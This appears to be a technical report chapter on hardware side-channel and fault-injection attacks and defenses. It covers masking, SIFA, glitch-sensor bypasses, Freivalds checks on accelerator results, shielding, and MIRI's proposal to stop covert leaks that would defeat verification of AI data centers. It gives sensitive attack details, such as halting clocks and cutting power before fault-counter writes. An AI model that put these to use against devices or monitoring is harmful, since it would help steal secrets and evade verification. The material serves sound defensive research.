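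Designers can easily underestimate how much noise a masked chip needs. *t-Probing (In-)Security* (2026) describes a single-trace attack on a masked step in post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The step generates a random polynomial with a fixed number of nonzero coefficients. Its masking was tenth-order, meaning that ten exact readings from the circuit would reveal nothing, and the proof of this was correct. The attack still succeeded at high noise levels, without any training on known secrets. In 2024, Hermelink and colleagues published a practical attack on another post-quantum component with a valid probing proof. Such a proof shows how many exact readings a circuit can withstand, but it doesn't establish that a particular chip is noisy enough.

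### When shares don't leak separately

All these results assume that the leakage from one share doesn't depend on the others. A processor can violate this assumption by loading one share into a register that still holds the other. Suppose the secret is 11110000 and the shares are 10101010 and 01011010. When the second share replaces the first, four bits switch, which is the Hamming weight of the secret. The two numbers match for any pair of shares, because the shares differ exactly where the secret has a 1, so the masking gives no protection at that instant.

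In hardware, the cause may be glitches, a term engineers also use when no attacker is involved. Signals reach a gate at slightly different times, so its output may switch several times before it settles. If z arrives last in the masked AND gate and its wire starts at 0, the output briefly carries a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁, the combination that the brackets were meant to prevent. A single wire then leaks information about a and b, even though the circuit is correct on paper.

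Designers can stop glitches from spreading by putting registers between stages of logic, because a register passes on its input only at a clock edge. Specialists discussed this use of registers and the extra hardware it takes at a March 2026 meeting, according to *Provable Security for Trustworthy Embedded Systems against Physical Attacks* (Hara and Nikova, 2026). *Domain Oriented Masking* (2016) presents an AES circuit that designers can build for any number of probes, with results for up to 15. Encryption takes the same number of clock cycles regardless of the number of probes.

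Registers don't prevent coupling between neighboring wires, which together act as a small capacitor. Suppose two such wires start at 0 and then carry the two shares of a bit. If the shares are equal, the voltage between the wires stays at zero. If they differ, which happens only when the secret is 1, the supply must charge the capacitor between them, so the extra energy depends directly on the secret. At the meeting, Takeshi Sugawara presented a masked circuit that also used a logic style meant to reduce coupling and make power consumption less dependent on data. Some leakage remained, and the participants couldn't determine whether coupling or a design error caused it.

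Even a weak direct leak matters when the noise is high. Suppose two shares each have a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, and coupling leaks the secret itself at a ratio of 0.0001. By the rule above, an attacker needs about 10⁴ traces whether they combine the shares or use the direct leak. If the designer makes the noise ten times stronger, combining the shares takes 10⁶ traces, but using the direct leak takes 10⁵. Duc, Faust and Standaert found the same pattern in simulations. They argue that imperfect masking can still make attacks harder, although the proofs no longer apply.

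Verification tools can find some of these flaws before a chip is manufactured. One such tool, aLeakator, which Quentin Meunier described at the meeting, simulates a processor running masked software and checks whether the value on any wire depends on a secret. Comparisons with real power traces from two ARM processor cores supported its results. Tools can check wires one at a time, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to check. A design with 10,000 signals has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples, even before accounting for different clock cycles. Models of the processor also leave out the package and circuit board, which can create further dependence between shares.

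### Reading every share at once

Some methods let an attacker read far more than a few wires. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues, 2020) used laser logic-state imaging to challenge the probing model. A laser scans the back of the chip while the supply voltage varies slightly, and the reflected light shows which transistors are switched on. The image can reveal the contents of all the registers at a chosen clock cycle. The attack recovered complete keys from masked AES hardware, and a single snapshot was enough when the attacker knew where the registers were.

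Shahin Tajik, one of those researchers, argued at the 2026 meeting that several techniques now give attackers an unlimited number of probes without touching any wires. Besides laser imaging, Tajik discussed impedance analysis, which sends a signal into the chip and measures how much is reflected. The reflection depends on which transistors are on, so it carries information even when no transistors are switching.

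Both techniques work best if the attacker can stop the clock. The device normally chooses new random shares for every run, so averaging many runs reveals nothing about a particular share. Stopping the clock keeps the shares fixed. Averaging 1,000 readings of the same share then raises a signal-to-noise ratio from 0.01 to 10, enough to read most bits directly. If the attacker can single out each share, ten shares take about 10,000 readings, instead of the roughly 10²⁰ traces in the usual rule. The number of readings grows in proportion to the number of shares, so adding more shares gives little protection.

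Many chips generate their clock internally, which makes it hard to stop from outside. Tajik reported the first demonstration of halting the system clock indirectly and extracting the state of the full circuit. Participants in the discussion noted that data can survive at a reduced supply voltage, within limits. A sensor that detects the low voltage may not help if its alarm has to pass through logic that needs the clock.

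Laser imaging requires access to the back of the chip, and the participants noted that optical and electromagnetic probing need careful tuning and long measurements. Hara and Nikova's summary gives no cost or success rate for halting the clock, so it is hard to judge how widely the method would work. But these techniques violate the 2003 theorem's assumption that an attacker has few probes and moves them slowly, and the 2003 paper had already ruled out a general defense against an attacker who reads everything. Tajik concluded that designers should concentrate on hardware that detects and responds to physical attacks.

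### The same problem with faults

Proofs of security against fault injection also assume limits on the attacker. The usual threshold model lets the attacker change only a fixed number of wires or gates. Dhooghe and Nikova (2023) object in *The Random Fault Model* that real attacks don't work this way. In their alternative, the attacker can target every wire and gate, but each fault succeeds only with limited probability. *Revisiting Fault Adversary Models* (2022) instead provides a model with adjustable settings for clock, voltage, electromagnetic and laser attacks.

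Neither the threshold model nor the random fault model covers an attack that disturbs a large part of the circuit with high probability, as an electromagnetic pulse might. *Fly Away* (Cassiers, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2025) introduced the uniform random fault model to cover such attacks, after researchers had broken schemes proved secure in narrower models. In the new model, the attacker can disturb the whole circuit and choose the probability of a fault on each wire.

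One defense against fault injection adds canaries, extra parts of the circuit that serve only to reveal faults. A broad disturbance is likely to change at least one. If it has an independent 10 percent chance of changing each of 100 canaries, the chance that it changes none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A laser aimed at a few transistors could avoid the canaries, so the circuit also needs protection against a small number of precise faults.

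An earlier theorem, from *Private Circuits II* by Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, covers even heavier tampering. It shows how to build circuits that keep their internal data secret from an attacker who changes an unlimited number of wires. Such a circuit erases its memory when it detects serious tampering, so it protects the secret but doesn't keep the device working.

An attacker can also use a fault to undo masking. If the fault forces the random number generator to output only zeros, then r is 0 and the second share, b ⊕ r, is the secret b itself. The masked circuit still produces correct results, so a check on its output would not reveal the fault. Ordinary power analysis then works as it would on an unmasked chip. The random number generator is often a separate module connected by a bus, so the attacker can target either the generator or the bus.

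## Redundant computation and fault sensors

Masking hides data but doesn't keep a computation correct, so devices need other defenses against faults. Redundant computation detects a fault's effect, usually by obtaining a result in two ways and comparing the outcomes. A sensor detects the cause, such as a voltage dip, a flash of light or an electromagnetic pulse. A comparison can catch an error regardless of the physical method that caused it, but it misses a fault that leaves the result unchanged. A sensor can detect a disturbance even when it changed nothing, but only if the sensor responds to that type of disturbance and is close enough.

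### Calculating twice

The simplest check is to run a calculation twice on the same circuit and release the result only if both runs agree. This takes about twice as long but needs little extra hardware. An attacker has to cause the same error in both runs to get a wrong result past the comparison. The errors match on average once in 255 attempts if each fault changes a byte to a random wrong value, but they always match if each fault sets the byte to zero. The comparison also misses a permanent defect that affects both runs alike, and a fault that corrupts the input before the first run.

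Running two copies of the circuit side by side saves the time of computing twice but roughly doubles the chip area and power. A laser aimed at one copy causes a mismatch, but a dip in the supply voltage reaches both copies at once and, because they are alike, may cause the same error in each. In a lockstep processor, two cores run the same program while a comparator continually checks their outputs. One core often runs a few clock cycles behind the other, so a brief glitch hits them at different points in the program and is less likely to cause matching errors. The comparison still misses errors in anything the cores share, such as unprotected memory, and an attacker can target the comparator.

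A device can also check a result by reversing the calculation. After encrypting a message, it decrypts the ciphertext and compares the output with the original. For AES this takes about as much computation as encrypting twice, but an attacker who repeats the same fault is less likely to escape detection, because decryption uses different steps. The check doesn't detect a change in the stored key, since decrypting with the same wrong key still returns the original message.

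Error-detecting codes can need much less extra data. A parity bit, which records whether a byte has an odd or even number of ones, adds only 12.5 percent. It detects any single flipped bit but misses any two. Longer codes miss fewer errors, but the usual linear codes miss the same errors whatever the data is, so an attacker who can choose the error can pick one of those. Nonlinear codes avoid this weakness. For example, a device could store each byte x together with x³, calculated in the byte arithmetic that AES uses. Any particular error then goes undetected for at most two of the 256 values of x. *IPM-RED* (2021) combines nonlinear codes with masking and proves that the error detection still works when the device adds and multiplies encoded values.

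Codes add more overhead to computation than to storage, because the chip has to compute new check bits at every step. *Who Watches the Watchers* cites a 2006 comparison in which many such schemes had about as much overhead as simple duplication.

Programmers can repeat important yes-or-no checks as well as calculations, but this helps less if the attacker can predict when each check happens. In *DeepCover DS28C36*, Abdellatif and Hériveaux attacked a secure memory chip from a cryptocurrency wallet. They scanned it with single laser pulses for several weeks without obtaining a protected page. They then recorded 100,000 power traces while the chip handled a request for an unlocked page, and another 100,000 after locking the page. Welch's t, the statistic used in leakage tests, showed differences between the two sets at two moments, which suggested that the chip checked the lock twice. Two laser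 pulses, one at each moment, released the page 99 percent of the time. The chip used no random delays, which would have made the checks harder to find and hit. The attack did not expose the permanently protected pages that hold private keys.

A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, might remove a repeated check in software because it seems unnecessary. *ML-based Detection of Glitch Attacks in Clock Signal Data* warns that such optimizations can leave a program vulnerable even if its source code is secure.

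### Faults that change nothing

Suppose a device encrypts every message twice, and an attacker forces one bit to 0 during one of the runs. If the bit was 1, the results usually differ and the device withholds its output. If the bit was already 0, the fault changes nothing and the device releases a correct ciphertext. The attacker can then infer that the bit was probably 0 without seeing a wrong result.

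Christophe Clavier described ineffective fault attacks in 2007, but they required a fault that reliably forced a value. In *SIFA* (2018), Dobraunig, Eichlseder and colleagues introduced statistical ineffective fault attacks, which only need a fault that changes some values more often than others. Suppose a fault turns each 1 in a byte into a 0 half the time and never does the reverse. The byte 00000000 never changes, while 11111111 stays the same about once in 256 attempts. If all byte values are equally likely, about 10 percent of runs give a correct result. In those runs the byte is 00000000 about 3.9 percent of the time, ten times as often as across all runs.

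To find an AES key, the attacker disturbs a byte just before the last step that mixes bytes together, and keeps the correct ciphertexts. The attacker then guesses four bytes of the last-round key and works backward from each ciphertext to the disturbed byte. With a wrong guess, the 256 possible values appear about equally often. With the right guess, some values appear more often than others. If p(x) is the fraction of ciphertexts that give the value x, the attacker keeps the guess with the highest score:

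Σ (p(x) − 1/256)²

The score measures only how uneven the distribution is, so the attacker doesn't need to know which values the fault favors. Four key bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, which a computer can search.

Dobraunig and colleagues used clock glitches to attack several versions of AES that encrypted everything twice. On one 8-bit microcontroller, about 1,000 disturbed encryptions produced the 220 correct ciphertexts they needed to find four key bytes. On another, about 1,300 produced only five correct ciphertexts, but these were enough because the fault was much more selective. Attacking a 32-bit processor took about 130,000 attempts. The equipment could make about 20 attempts a second, so collecting the data took between a minute and two hours.

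Encrypting three or ten times instead of two doesn't help if the device still requires all the results to match, because the attacker disturbs only one run. Returning a random value instead of withholding the output doesn't help either, because the attacker can encrypt the same message again without a fault and see whether the two ciphertexts match.

Masking may not prevent this attack. One share alone reveals nothing about a secret, but a single fault can reveal more than one share, according to an online demonstration by TU Graz, the university where most of the attack's inventors worked. In the masked AND gate described earlier, flipping one share of *a* as it enters the gate flips *a* itself. As with an unmasked AND gate, whether the output changes then reveals *b*, even though *b* is split into shares. Members of the same group used this approach to attack AES protected by both masking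 and duplication, with one fault per encryption.

Correcting errors, instead of only detecting them, prevents the single-fault attack. If a device encrypts three times and returns the majority result, one fault never affects the output, so the attacker learns nothing. This requires at least three times as much computation. Dobraunig and colleagues point out that a second fault can defeat this defense. The attacker disturbs another of the three runs at random, so the device has a majority only if the first fault changed nothing.

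*Protecting against Statistical Ineffective Fault Attacks* (Daemen, Dobraunig and colleagues, 2020) presents a solution for single faults that uses fewer resources, about twice as many as masking alone. It builds the nonlinear parts of ciphers from Toffoli gates, which turn the inputs *a*, *b* and *c* into *a*, *b* and *c* ⊕ *ab*. Because *a* is also an output, flipping it always leaves an error that a later comparison can detect, even if *ab* is unchanged. Masking protects against faults that force a bit to 0 or 1, because whether such a fault changes anything depends on a random share. For AES, the device must also check for errors after every S-box. Another design in the paper works for any circuit but needs more frequent checks.

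Such defenses are easy to get subtly wrong. RS-Mask, proposed in 2020, was designed to keep intermediate values evenly distributed even after a fault. Toprakhisar, Nikova and Nikov (2025), in *Picking up the Fallen Mask*, found that RS-Mask used a special circuit to handle an S-box input of zero. A fault in that circuit changed the output only for certain input values, which let an attacker identify those values. They proposed a repair and noted that fault defenses, unlike defenses against power leakage, lack a standard evaluation method.

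A device can also limit the number of faults. Dobraunig and colleagues consider fault counters effective if they are reliable, but warn that an attacker may spot the counter's memory write in the power trace and cut the power before the write finishes. Ledger Donjon later used much the same attack on the Tangem card. Changing the key frequently avoids this problem and also limits power analysis.

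### Checking a matrix product

Checking a cipher costs about as much as running it. Matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the work in a neural network, is much cheaper to check than to do. Suppose a chip reports that the product of two n × n matrices A and B is C. In a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s, the checker picks a random vector r and tests whether:

A(Br) = Cr

Each of the three multiplications by a vector takes about 2n² operations, for a total of about 6n², while the full product takes about 2n³. For n = 8,192, the check takes about 4 × 10⁸ operations and the product about 1.1 × 10¹², so the check adds about 0.04 percent to the operation count.

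For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If r is (1, 2), then Br is (17, 23), and both A(Br) and Cr are (63, 143). If a fault changes the 50 in C to 51, Cr becomes (63, 145), which doesn't match A(Br), so the test fails.

An error goes undetected only if it cancels out when multiplied by r. For example, changing the second row to (45, 49) would pass this test, since 45 + 2 × 49 is still 143. The checker must therefore keep r secret until the chip has committed to its answer. If the entries of r are random zeros and ones, a wrong product passes at most half the time, and ten independent tests reduce the chance to at most 1 in 1,024. For exact arithmetic over a finite field, *Maverick* (2026) bounds the chance for one test at one divided by the number of elements in the field, which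 is about 1 in 2 billion for a field with 2³¹ − 1 elements.

The test's share of the running time is larger than its share of the operations. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured the test's running time on three hardware platforms, with ten random vectors per test, and found that the relative overhead falls as the matrices grow. But AI accelerators, the chips specialized for matrix arithmetic, work less efficiently on the narrow matrices in the test than on large square ones.

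*Maverick* also points out that the test saves no computation when a chip multiplies a matrix by a single vector, as a language model mostly does when it writes one reply at a time. The checker can still save work if the matrix A stays the same, as a trained model's weights do. It calculates the row vector rA once and keeps both r and rA secret. For each new input b and reported result c, it then tests whether (rA)b = rc. For n = 8,192, this takes about 33,000 operations, while repeating the multiplication would take 134 million.

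Rounding makes the test less exact. Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a limited number of digits. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that sums in these formats depend on the order of addition. In the 16-bit BF16 format, for example, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. Two chips that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore return different answers even when both work correctly.

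The checker has to allow for these rounding differences, and an attacker can hide errors that are smaller than the allowance. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation, using mathematical limits on rounding error and measurements of typical errors. If two parties disagree about a result, its procedure narrows the dispute to one operation and checks that operation. Models that use whole numbers can avoid rounding differences in their matrix products, but not necessarily in other steps.

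A successful test shows only that C is the product of the A and B that the checker used. If an attacker changed the weights in memory beforehand, the chip can multiply the wrong weights correctly and pass. The operations between matrix products need their own checks. A fault might also skip the checker's final yes-or-no decision, so it is safer to run the checker on separate hardware. Someone who trusts neither machine can verify the result with a cryptographic proof of computation, but producing one takes far more computation.

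### Checksums and silent data corruption

Checksums can also locate an error. In a method that Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published in 1984, the chip appends a row of column totals to A and a column of row totals to B before multiplying them. The product then includes its own row and column totals. In the small example, the correct row totals are 41 and 93, and the column totals are 62 and 72. If a fault changes the 50 to 51, the entries in the second row and the second column each add up to 1 too many, so the chip can find the wrong entry and correct it. For n = 8,192, the method adds about 0.05 percent more work.

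Checksums detect accidental faults better than deliberate ones. They are equivalent to Freivalds's test with a vector of ones, which an attacker knows in advance. An attacker who can change four entries can add 1 to two of them and subtract 1 from the other two without changing any total.

Accidental errors matter in a large data center because a defective chip can return wrong results without reporting a problem, a failure called silent data corruption. Meta's 2024 account of training its Llama 3 language model lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. *How Meta Keeps Its AI Hardware Reliable* (2025) puts the rate at roughly one device in a thousand. At that rate, a cluster of that size would contain about 16 affected chips.

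*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared healthy cloud machines with ones that production tests had flagged as faulty. The faulty machines' errors were usually small at each training step, but the models drifted toward different weights from those trained on healthy machines. Repeating a calculation on another machine can show that a result is wrong, but an operator may still struggle to tell whether sabotage or a defective chip caused the error.

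### Sensors and false alarms

Intel chose a single circuit that checks whether signals still arrive on time, rather than separate sensors for voltage, clock speed, temperature and light. Nemiroff and Tokunaga (2022) describe it in *Tunable Replica Circuit for Fault-Injection Detection*. At each clock edge, a flip-flop sends a new value along a short path and a deliberately slow chain of gates. An exclusive-or gate compares the two ends, and the circuit raises an alarm if they still differ at the next clock edge.

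In the timing example from the first section, the slowest path takes 0.9 nanoseconds and the clock period is 1 nanosecond. A detector with a delay of 0.95 nanoseconds would normally finish within the clock period, without triggering the alarm. If a voltage dip slowed everything by 10 percent, the detector's signal would take 1.045 nanoseconds and trigger the alarm, while the slowest path would take 0.99 nanoseconds and still produce the correct result. The same detector can respond to an early clock edge, heat or an electromagnetic pulse.

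The delay has to suit each chip, because manufacturing variations make some faster than others. If it is too short, the detector misses glitches, and if it is too long, ordinary fluctuations trigger it. Intel's first version missed some glitches, but after recalibration it detected glitches of every length the engineers tried, with no false alarms. Intel used it in its 12th-generation Core processors to protect a security subsystem. When the detector raises an alarm, the subsystem resets while the rest of the chip keeps running. According to Dark Reading's *Intel Adds New Circuit to Chips to Ward Off Motherboard Exploits*, Nemiroff said the circuit might be added to servers later.

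The harm from a false alarm depends on how the chip responds. If each chip had one false alarm in ten years, a data center with 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day. It could tolerate that many if each caused a brief reset, but not if each permanently erased a key.

Riscure, a security laboratory that Intel hired, failed to break the subsystem with clock, voltage or electromagnetic glitches. The tests did not cover lasers. Nemiroff and Tokunaga also acknowledge that the detector doesn't react if the voltage and clock frequency rise together, because the higher voltage speeds up the delay chain enough to keep pace with the clock. Separate voltage and clock sensors could detect this.

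Askeland and colleagues bypassed a copy of the design. The exclusive-or gate takes a moment to respond, so if a second clock edge follows the first soon enough, the detector records the gate's old output and raises no alarm. The protected circuit is much slower, so it captures a wrong value. On a programmable chip, the attack worked when the edges were less than about 1.4 nanoseconds apart, while the AES circuit needed almost 6 nanoseconds to produce a correct result. With glitches from a separate board, at most about half the attempts succeeded undetected. Lowering the supply voltage from 1 volt to 0.93 raised the rate to nearly 100 percent.

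These faults were imprecise. In the best settings for this detector, only 12 of 10,000 attempts produced an undetected error suitable for differential fault analysis, though two such errors are usually enough to find an AES key. Askeland and colleagues reported the attack to Intel but think it is unlikely to work on Intel's processors, whose gates are much faster. Many chips also generate their own clock from an external reference, which filters out such short glitches. Two other detectors had different weaknesses, and combining one of them with the Intel-style design would have stopped all four attacks the researchers tried.

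A laser can hit a spot between light sensors, and packing the sensors densely takes up a lot of chip area. A metal shield over the front of the chip doesn't help against a laser aimed at the back. Some newer detectors instead measure the current that a laser causes in the silicon beneath the transistors. In *SPRED*, Farheen, Tajik and Forte warn that an attacker with several laser beams could suppress the alarm by hitting its circuit and the target at the same time.

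Their design replaces an important gate with several smaller copies that share the same input and output. If the copies are far enough apart, a laser spot strongly disturbs only one of them, and the others keep the output correct. In simulations of an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, using four copies raised the laser power needed to cause an error from 1.03 to 1.93 watts for one input and from 0.129 to 0.237 watts for the other. Neither threshold doubled, and both are still below the 2.4 watts that the laser used by Abdellatif and Hériveaux can deliver.

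Distance may be a better defense against several beams. The beams all have to pass through the same lens, so at 20-fold magnification they can't be more than about 500 micrometers apart. Farheen and colleagues propose spreading the copies of the alarm gate farther apart than that, so the beams can't reach them all at once. They tested the design only in simulations of individual gates, and an attacker with two separate lenses might still get around it.

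## Shielding, power filters and tamper-responding enclosures

A metal enclosure can weaken the signals a machine gives off before they reach an eavesdropper, and filters can do the same on the cables that pass through its walls. Error checks and fault sensors don't reduce these signals. Some enclosures also detect a break-in and erase the secrets inside before the intruder reaches them.

### Why metal blocks radio waves

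A radio wave that hits a metal sheet drives currents in the metal. These reflect much of the wave and turn some of the rest into heat, and the field that remains weakens exponentially with depth. It falls to about 37 percent of its strength at the surface over a distance called the skin depth:

δ = √(ρ/(πfμ))

Here ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the frequency and μ is the magnetic permeability, which measures how strongly the metal responds to a magnetic field. Each skin depth of metal weakens the field by another 8.7 dB.

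The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) puts the skin depth of mild steel at about 7 micrometers at 800 megahertz, a frequency at which some memory modules radiate. A millimeter of steel is therefore about 140 skin depths thick and absorbs some 1,200 dB, far more than needed.

Low frequencies penetrate much farther. At 1 kilohertz, the skin depth of steel is about 0.4 millimeters, so the same sheet absorbs only about 21 dB. At 60 hertz, the US power grid frequency, it absorbs about 5 dB. Reflection adds little, because the low-frequency fields near a machine are often mainly magnetic, and metal reflects those poorly.

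### Doors, vents and pipes

At radio frequencies, a shielded room's performance depends more on its openings than on its metal. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (1988), a handbook from the US Navy's construction command, ranks doors as the main limit, followed by seams, metal conductors that pass through the wall, and openings for air and drainage. Many doors use rows of springy metal fingers to make contact all the way around the frame. The handbook cites an Army study in which some types lost as much as 15 dB of shielding in four months of routine use, which lets through about 30 times as much power.

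Air can pass through a metal honeycomb that blocks radio waves. A tube carries only waves above a certain cutoff frequency, and weakens slower ones along its length. For a round tube with diameter D and length L:

cutoff = 176/D gigahertz (with D in millimeters)

attenuation = 31.9 L/D decibels (well below the cutoff)

A typical cell is a quarter of an inch (6.35 millimeters) wide and an inch deep. Its cutoff is about 28 gigahertz, and it weakens a 10-gigahertz wave by about 119 dB. Each cell has to weaken waves more than the enclosure as a whole does, because the leakage through thousands of cells adds up.

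Coolant pipes are harder to shield because the liquid lets lower frequencies through. An empty pipe 51 millimeters wide blocks everything below about 3.5 gigahertz if it is long enough. *MIL-HDBK-419A*, a US military handbook on grounding and shielding, warns that an insulating material with a high dielectric constant considerably lowers this cutoff. Water lowers it about ninefold, to roughly 0.4 gigahertz, so an 800-megahertz signal that the empty pipe would stop could travel through the full one. An insert with many narrow channels raises the cutoff but makes the coolant harder to pump.

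A metal pipe can also carry signals out, as a wire would. NAVFAC therefore calls for a nonmetallic section at least six inches long, starting within two inches of the shield.

### Power filters

A power cable has to supply electricity without leaking data. The usual solution is a low-pass filter, which combines inductors in series with the cable and capacitors between the cable and ground. The inductors resist rapid changes in current, and the capacitors divert them to ground.

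Take an inductor of 100 microhenries and a capacitor of 10 microfarads. At 60 hertz, the inductor's impedance is only 0.04 ohms and the capacitor's is 265 ohms, so the power passes almost unaffected. At 1 megahertz, the inductor's impedance is 628 ohms and the capacitor's is 0.016 ohms, so only about one part in 40,000 of an unwanted voltage gets through, a reduction of 92 dB. The changeover happens around 5 kilohertz:

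cutoff = 1/(2π√(LC))

Lowering the cutoff to 500 hertz would require making L times C a hundred times larger. If the inductor alone grew that much, driving 100 amperes through it at 60 hertz would take 377 volts. If the capacitor grew that much instead, it would draw about 90 amperes from a 240-volt supply even with every computer switched off. Practical filters therefore let through frequencies well above 60 hertz, along with slow changes in a machine's power draw. An observer measuring the supply line outside the enclosure can still see when a heavy computation starts and stops.

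Installed filters may also perform worse than they did in laboratory tests. The tests use a standard 50-ohm circuit, while real power lines and loads have different and changing impedances. High current can also saturate an inductor's core, which raises the filter's cutoff frequency. NAVFAC reports early measurements in which installed filters fell 20 to 30 dB short of the required 100 dB of attenuation at frequencies from 14 kilohertz to several megahertz.

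### What a 100 dB enclosure involves

The best-known benchmark for shielded rooms is NSA 94-106, a specification from the US National Security Agency. Krieger Specialty Products' *Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielding Principles* (2015), a guide from a maker of shielded doors, lists the required attenuation as 100 dB from 100 megahertz to 10 gigahertz. For magnetic fields, the requirement is also 100 dB at 1 megahertz, but it drops to 56 dB at 10 kilohertz and 20 dB at 1 kilohertz, about what a millimeter of steel absorbs. ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026) describes a room sold for this use that is rated at 20 dB at 1 kilohertz, no higher than the specification requires.

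In free space, 100 dB of attenuation has the same effect as moving the eavesdropper 100,000 times farther away. Kuhn calculated that 60 dB would be adequate against an eavesdropper 30 meters away, if the equipment inside met the ordinary interference limits for offices. An eavesdropper 30 centimeters from the wall would be 100 times closer, which adds 40 dB and brings the requirement to 100 dB.

NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994) reflects how easily a shielded room can leak. Testers have to measure around the whole door frame, the air ducts, the filters and every accessible joint, and the lowest reading counts as the attenuation of the entire enclosure. The room has to keep that performance for five years without major maintenance. Its power isolation has to provide 100 dB from as low as 1 kilohertz, and the voltage drop in the filters may not exceed 2 percent.

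Ordinary secure rooms don't reach this level of shielding. ICD 705, the US standard for rooms that handle intelligence, allows foil between two layers of drywall, according to In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*. The screws that hold the second layer perforate the foil, and the floor and ceiling may have no continuous shield. Customers often confuse ICD 705 with NSA 94-106. For AI systems, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes both, with NSA 94-106 racks around the machines that process the most sensitive models.

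An AI rack is hard to put in such a box. A rack that uses 130 kilowatts from a 415-volt three-phase supply would draw about 180 amperes per phase. NAVFAC advised keeping individual filters below 100 amperes where possible, because most manufacturers couldn't test larger ones. If water removes all but 20 kilowatts of the heat, and air warms by 15 °C as it removes the rest, the fans have to move about 1.1 cubic meters of air per second. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011) specifies the pressure loss of honeycomb vents at an air speed of 3 meters per second. At that speed, the rack would need about 0.37 square meters of honeycomb for incoming air and the same area for outgoing air.

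Optical fiber can carry data across the shield without a filter because it doesn't conduct electricity. But a training cluster needs hundreds of fibers, each passing through a narrow metal tube, and technicians have to open the enclosure's doors for repairs. MIRI cites both as the reason for not relying on 100 dB enclosures around AI racks.

### How much information a weak signal can carry

Attenuation in decibels doesn't directly show how much an eavesdropper could learn. The Shannon–Hartley theorem provides the link. For a channel with bandwidth B, signal power S and random noise of power N, the highest rate at which anyone can send data reliably is:

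C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Suppose an unshielded machine's signal fills a 1-gigahertz band and arrives 38 dB above the noise, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 6,300. The signal can then carry at most 12.6 gigabits per second. With 100 dB of shielding, it arrives 62 dB below the noise and can carry at most about 900 bits per second.

The first 38 dB of shielding only reduces the limit from 12.6 gigabits per second to 1 gigabit per second. While the signal is stronger than the noise, the rate falls slowly because of the logarithm. Once the signal is much weaker than the noise, the rate is almost proportional to S/N, so every further 10 dB cuts it tenfold. The remaining 62 dB therefore reduces the rate by a factor of about a million.

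The theorem covers every method of encoding and decoding, including averaging repeated signals, which takes more time for each bit. Accidental emissions usually leak less than the limit, because nobody designed them to carry data efficiently. Slow magnetic fields pass through steel, but their small bandwidth keeps the limit low, so they are less dangerous than they seem.

### Why shielding protects weights better than keys

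A slow leak exposes a short key long before it exposes terabytes of data. The table shows how long it would take to copy secrets of different sizes, including AI model weights.

| Secret | At 1 kilobit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 0.26 seconds | 0.26 milliseconds |
| Ten-page document (30,000 characters) | 4 minutes | 0.24 seconds |
| Model with 70 billion 8-bit weights | 18 years | 6.5 days |
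| One terabyte of weights | 250 years | 93 days |

A defender who wants only to prevent theft of the weights can therefore tolerate a small leak, but the limit has to apply to all leaks combined. A thousand channels that each leak 1 kilobit per second add up to the rate in the right-hand column.

Protecting the key in the same way is much harder. To make it take a year to leak, the rate would have to be about 8 millionths of a bit per second, which would require another 81 dB of attenuation when the signal is already 62 dB below the noise. And if the owner keeps encrypted copies of the weights elsewhere, a thief with the key can steal and decrypt one of those instead of getting the weights out through the shield. Keys need other protection, such as masking, frequent replacement and storage in a module that erases them when somebody breaks in.

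### A proposal for whole data centers

MIRI applied this arithmetic to a possible international agreement on AI, under which a verifier would monitor a data center's network connections to check that the owner uses the chips only as agreed. The owner could defeat this monitoring by passing data through another channel. MIRI aims to limit such leaks to a few kilobits per second rather than eliminate them.

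One proposal puts a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, with metal sheets between the racks. Cables, pipes and air enter through ducts with at least two right-angle bends. The power cables have filters, and coolant falls through open air into a transparent tank, which breaks the continuous column of water. The verifier also generates radio noise inside the enclosure and listens for signals that shouldn't be there. It knows exactly what noise it is producing, so it can subtract that noise from its recordings. MIRI cites a demonstration on ordinary radios that removed 39 dB of noise this way.

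Noise can replace some of the shielding. If a metal sheet between two racks weakens a signal by 40 dB and the noise at the receiving rack is 22 dB stronger than the original signal, the signal ends up 62 dB below the noise. The study's formula multiplies the two effects this way, which is valid only if the noise reaches the receiver without passing through the same barrier. For a receiver outside the enclosure, the metal weakens the noise as much as the signal. If that noise is still the strongest noise there, the signal is only 22 dB below it, which would allow about 9 megabits per second in a 1-gigahertz band. The walls then have to weaken the signal to well below the natural noise outside.

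Power cables need the same treatment, because commercial filters usually let frequencies of a few kilohertz through. MIRI calculates that a 10-kilohertz gap in which the signal is as strong as the noise could carry 10 kilobits per second per cable, or 640 kilobits per second across the 64 power cables of an eight-rack group. It expects added noise to reduce the rate to tens of bits per second per cable.

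The parts would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' price of $32 million. The range is wide mainly because manufacturers now build such filters largely by hand, and nobody knows what they would cost in volume. The estimate excludes guards and inspections. It apparently also excludes one of the options for the fiber links, in which the verifier's equipment converts every optical signal to an electrical one and back so that no light from the owner's machines leaves the enclosure. For training clusters, the study puts the cost of this conversion at a single-digit percentage of the servers' cost, which would exceed the whole estimate for the parts.

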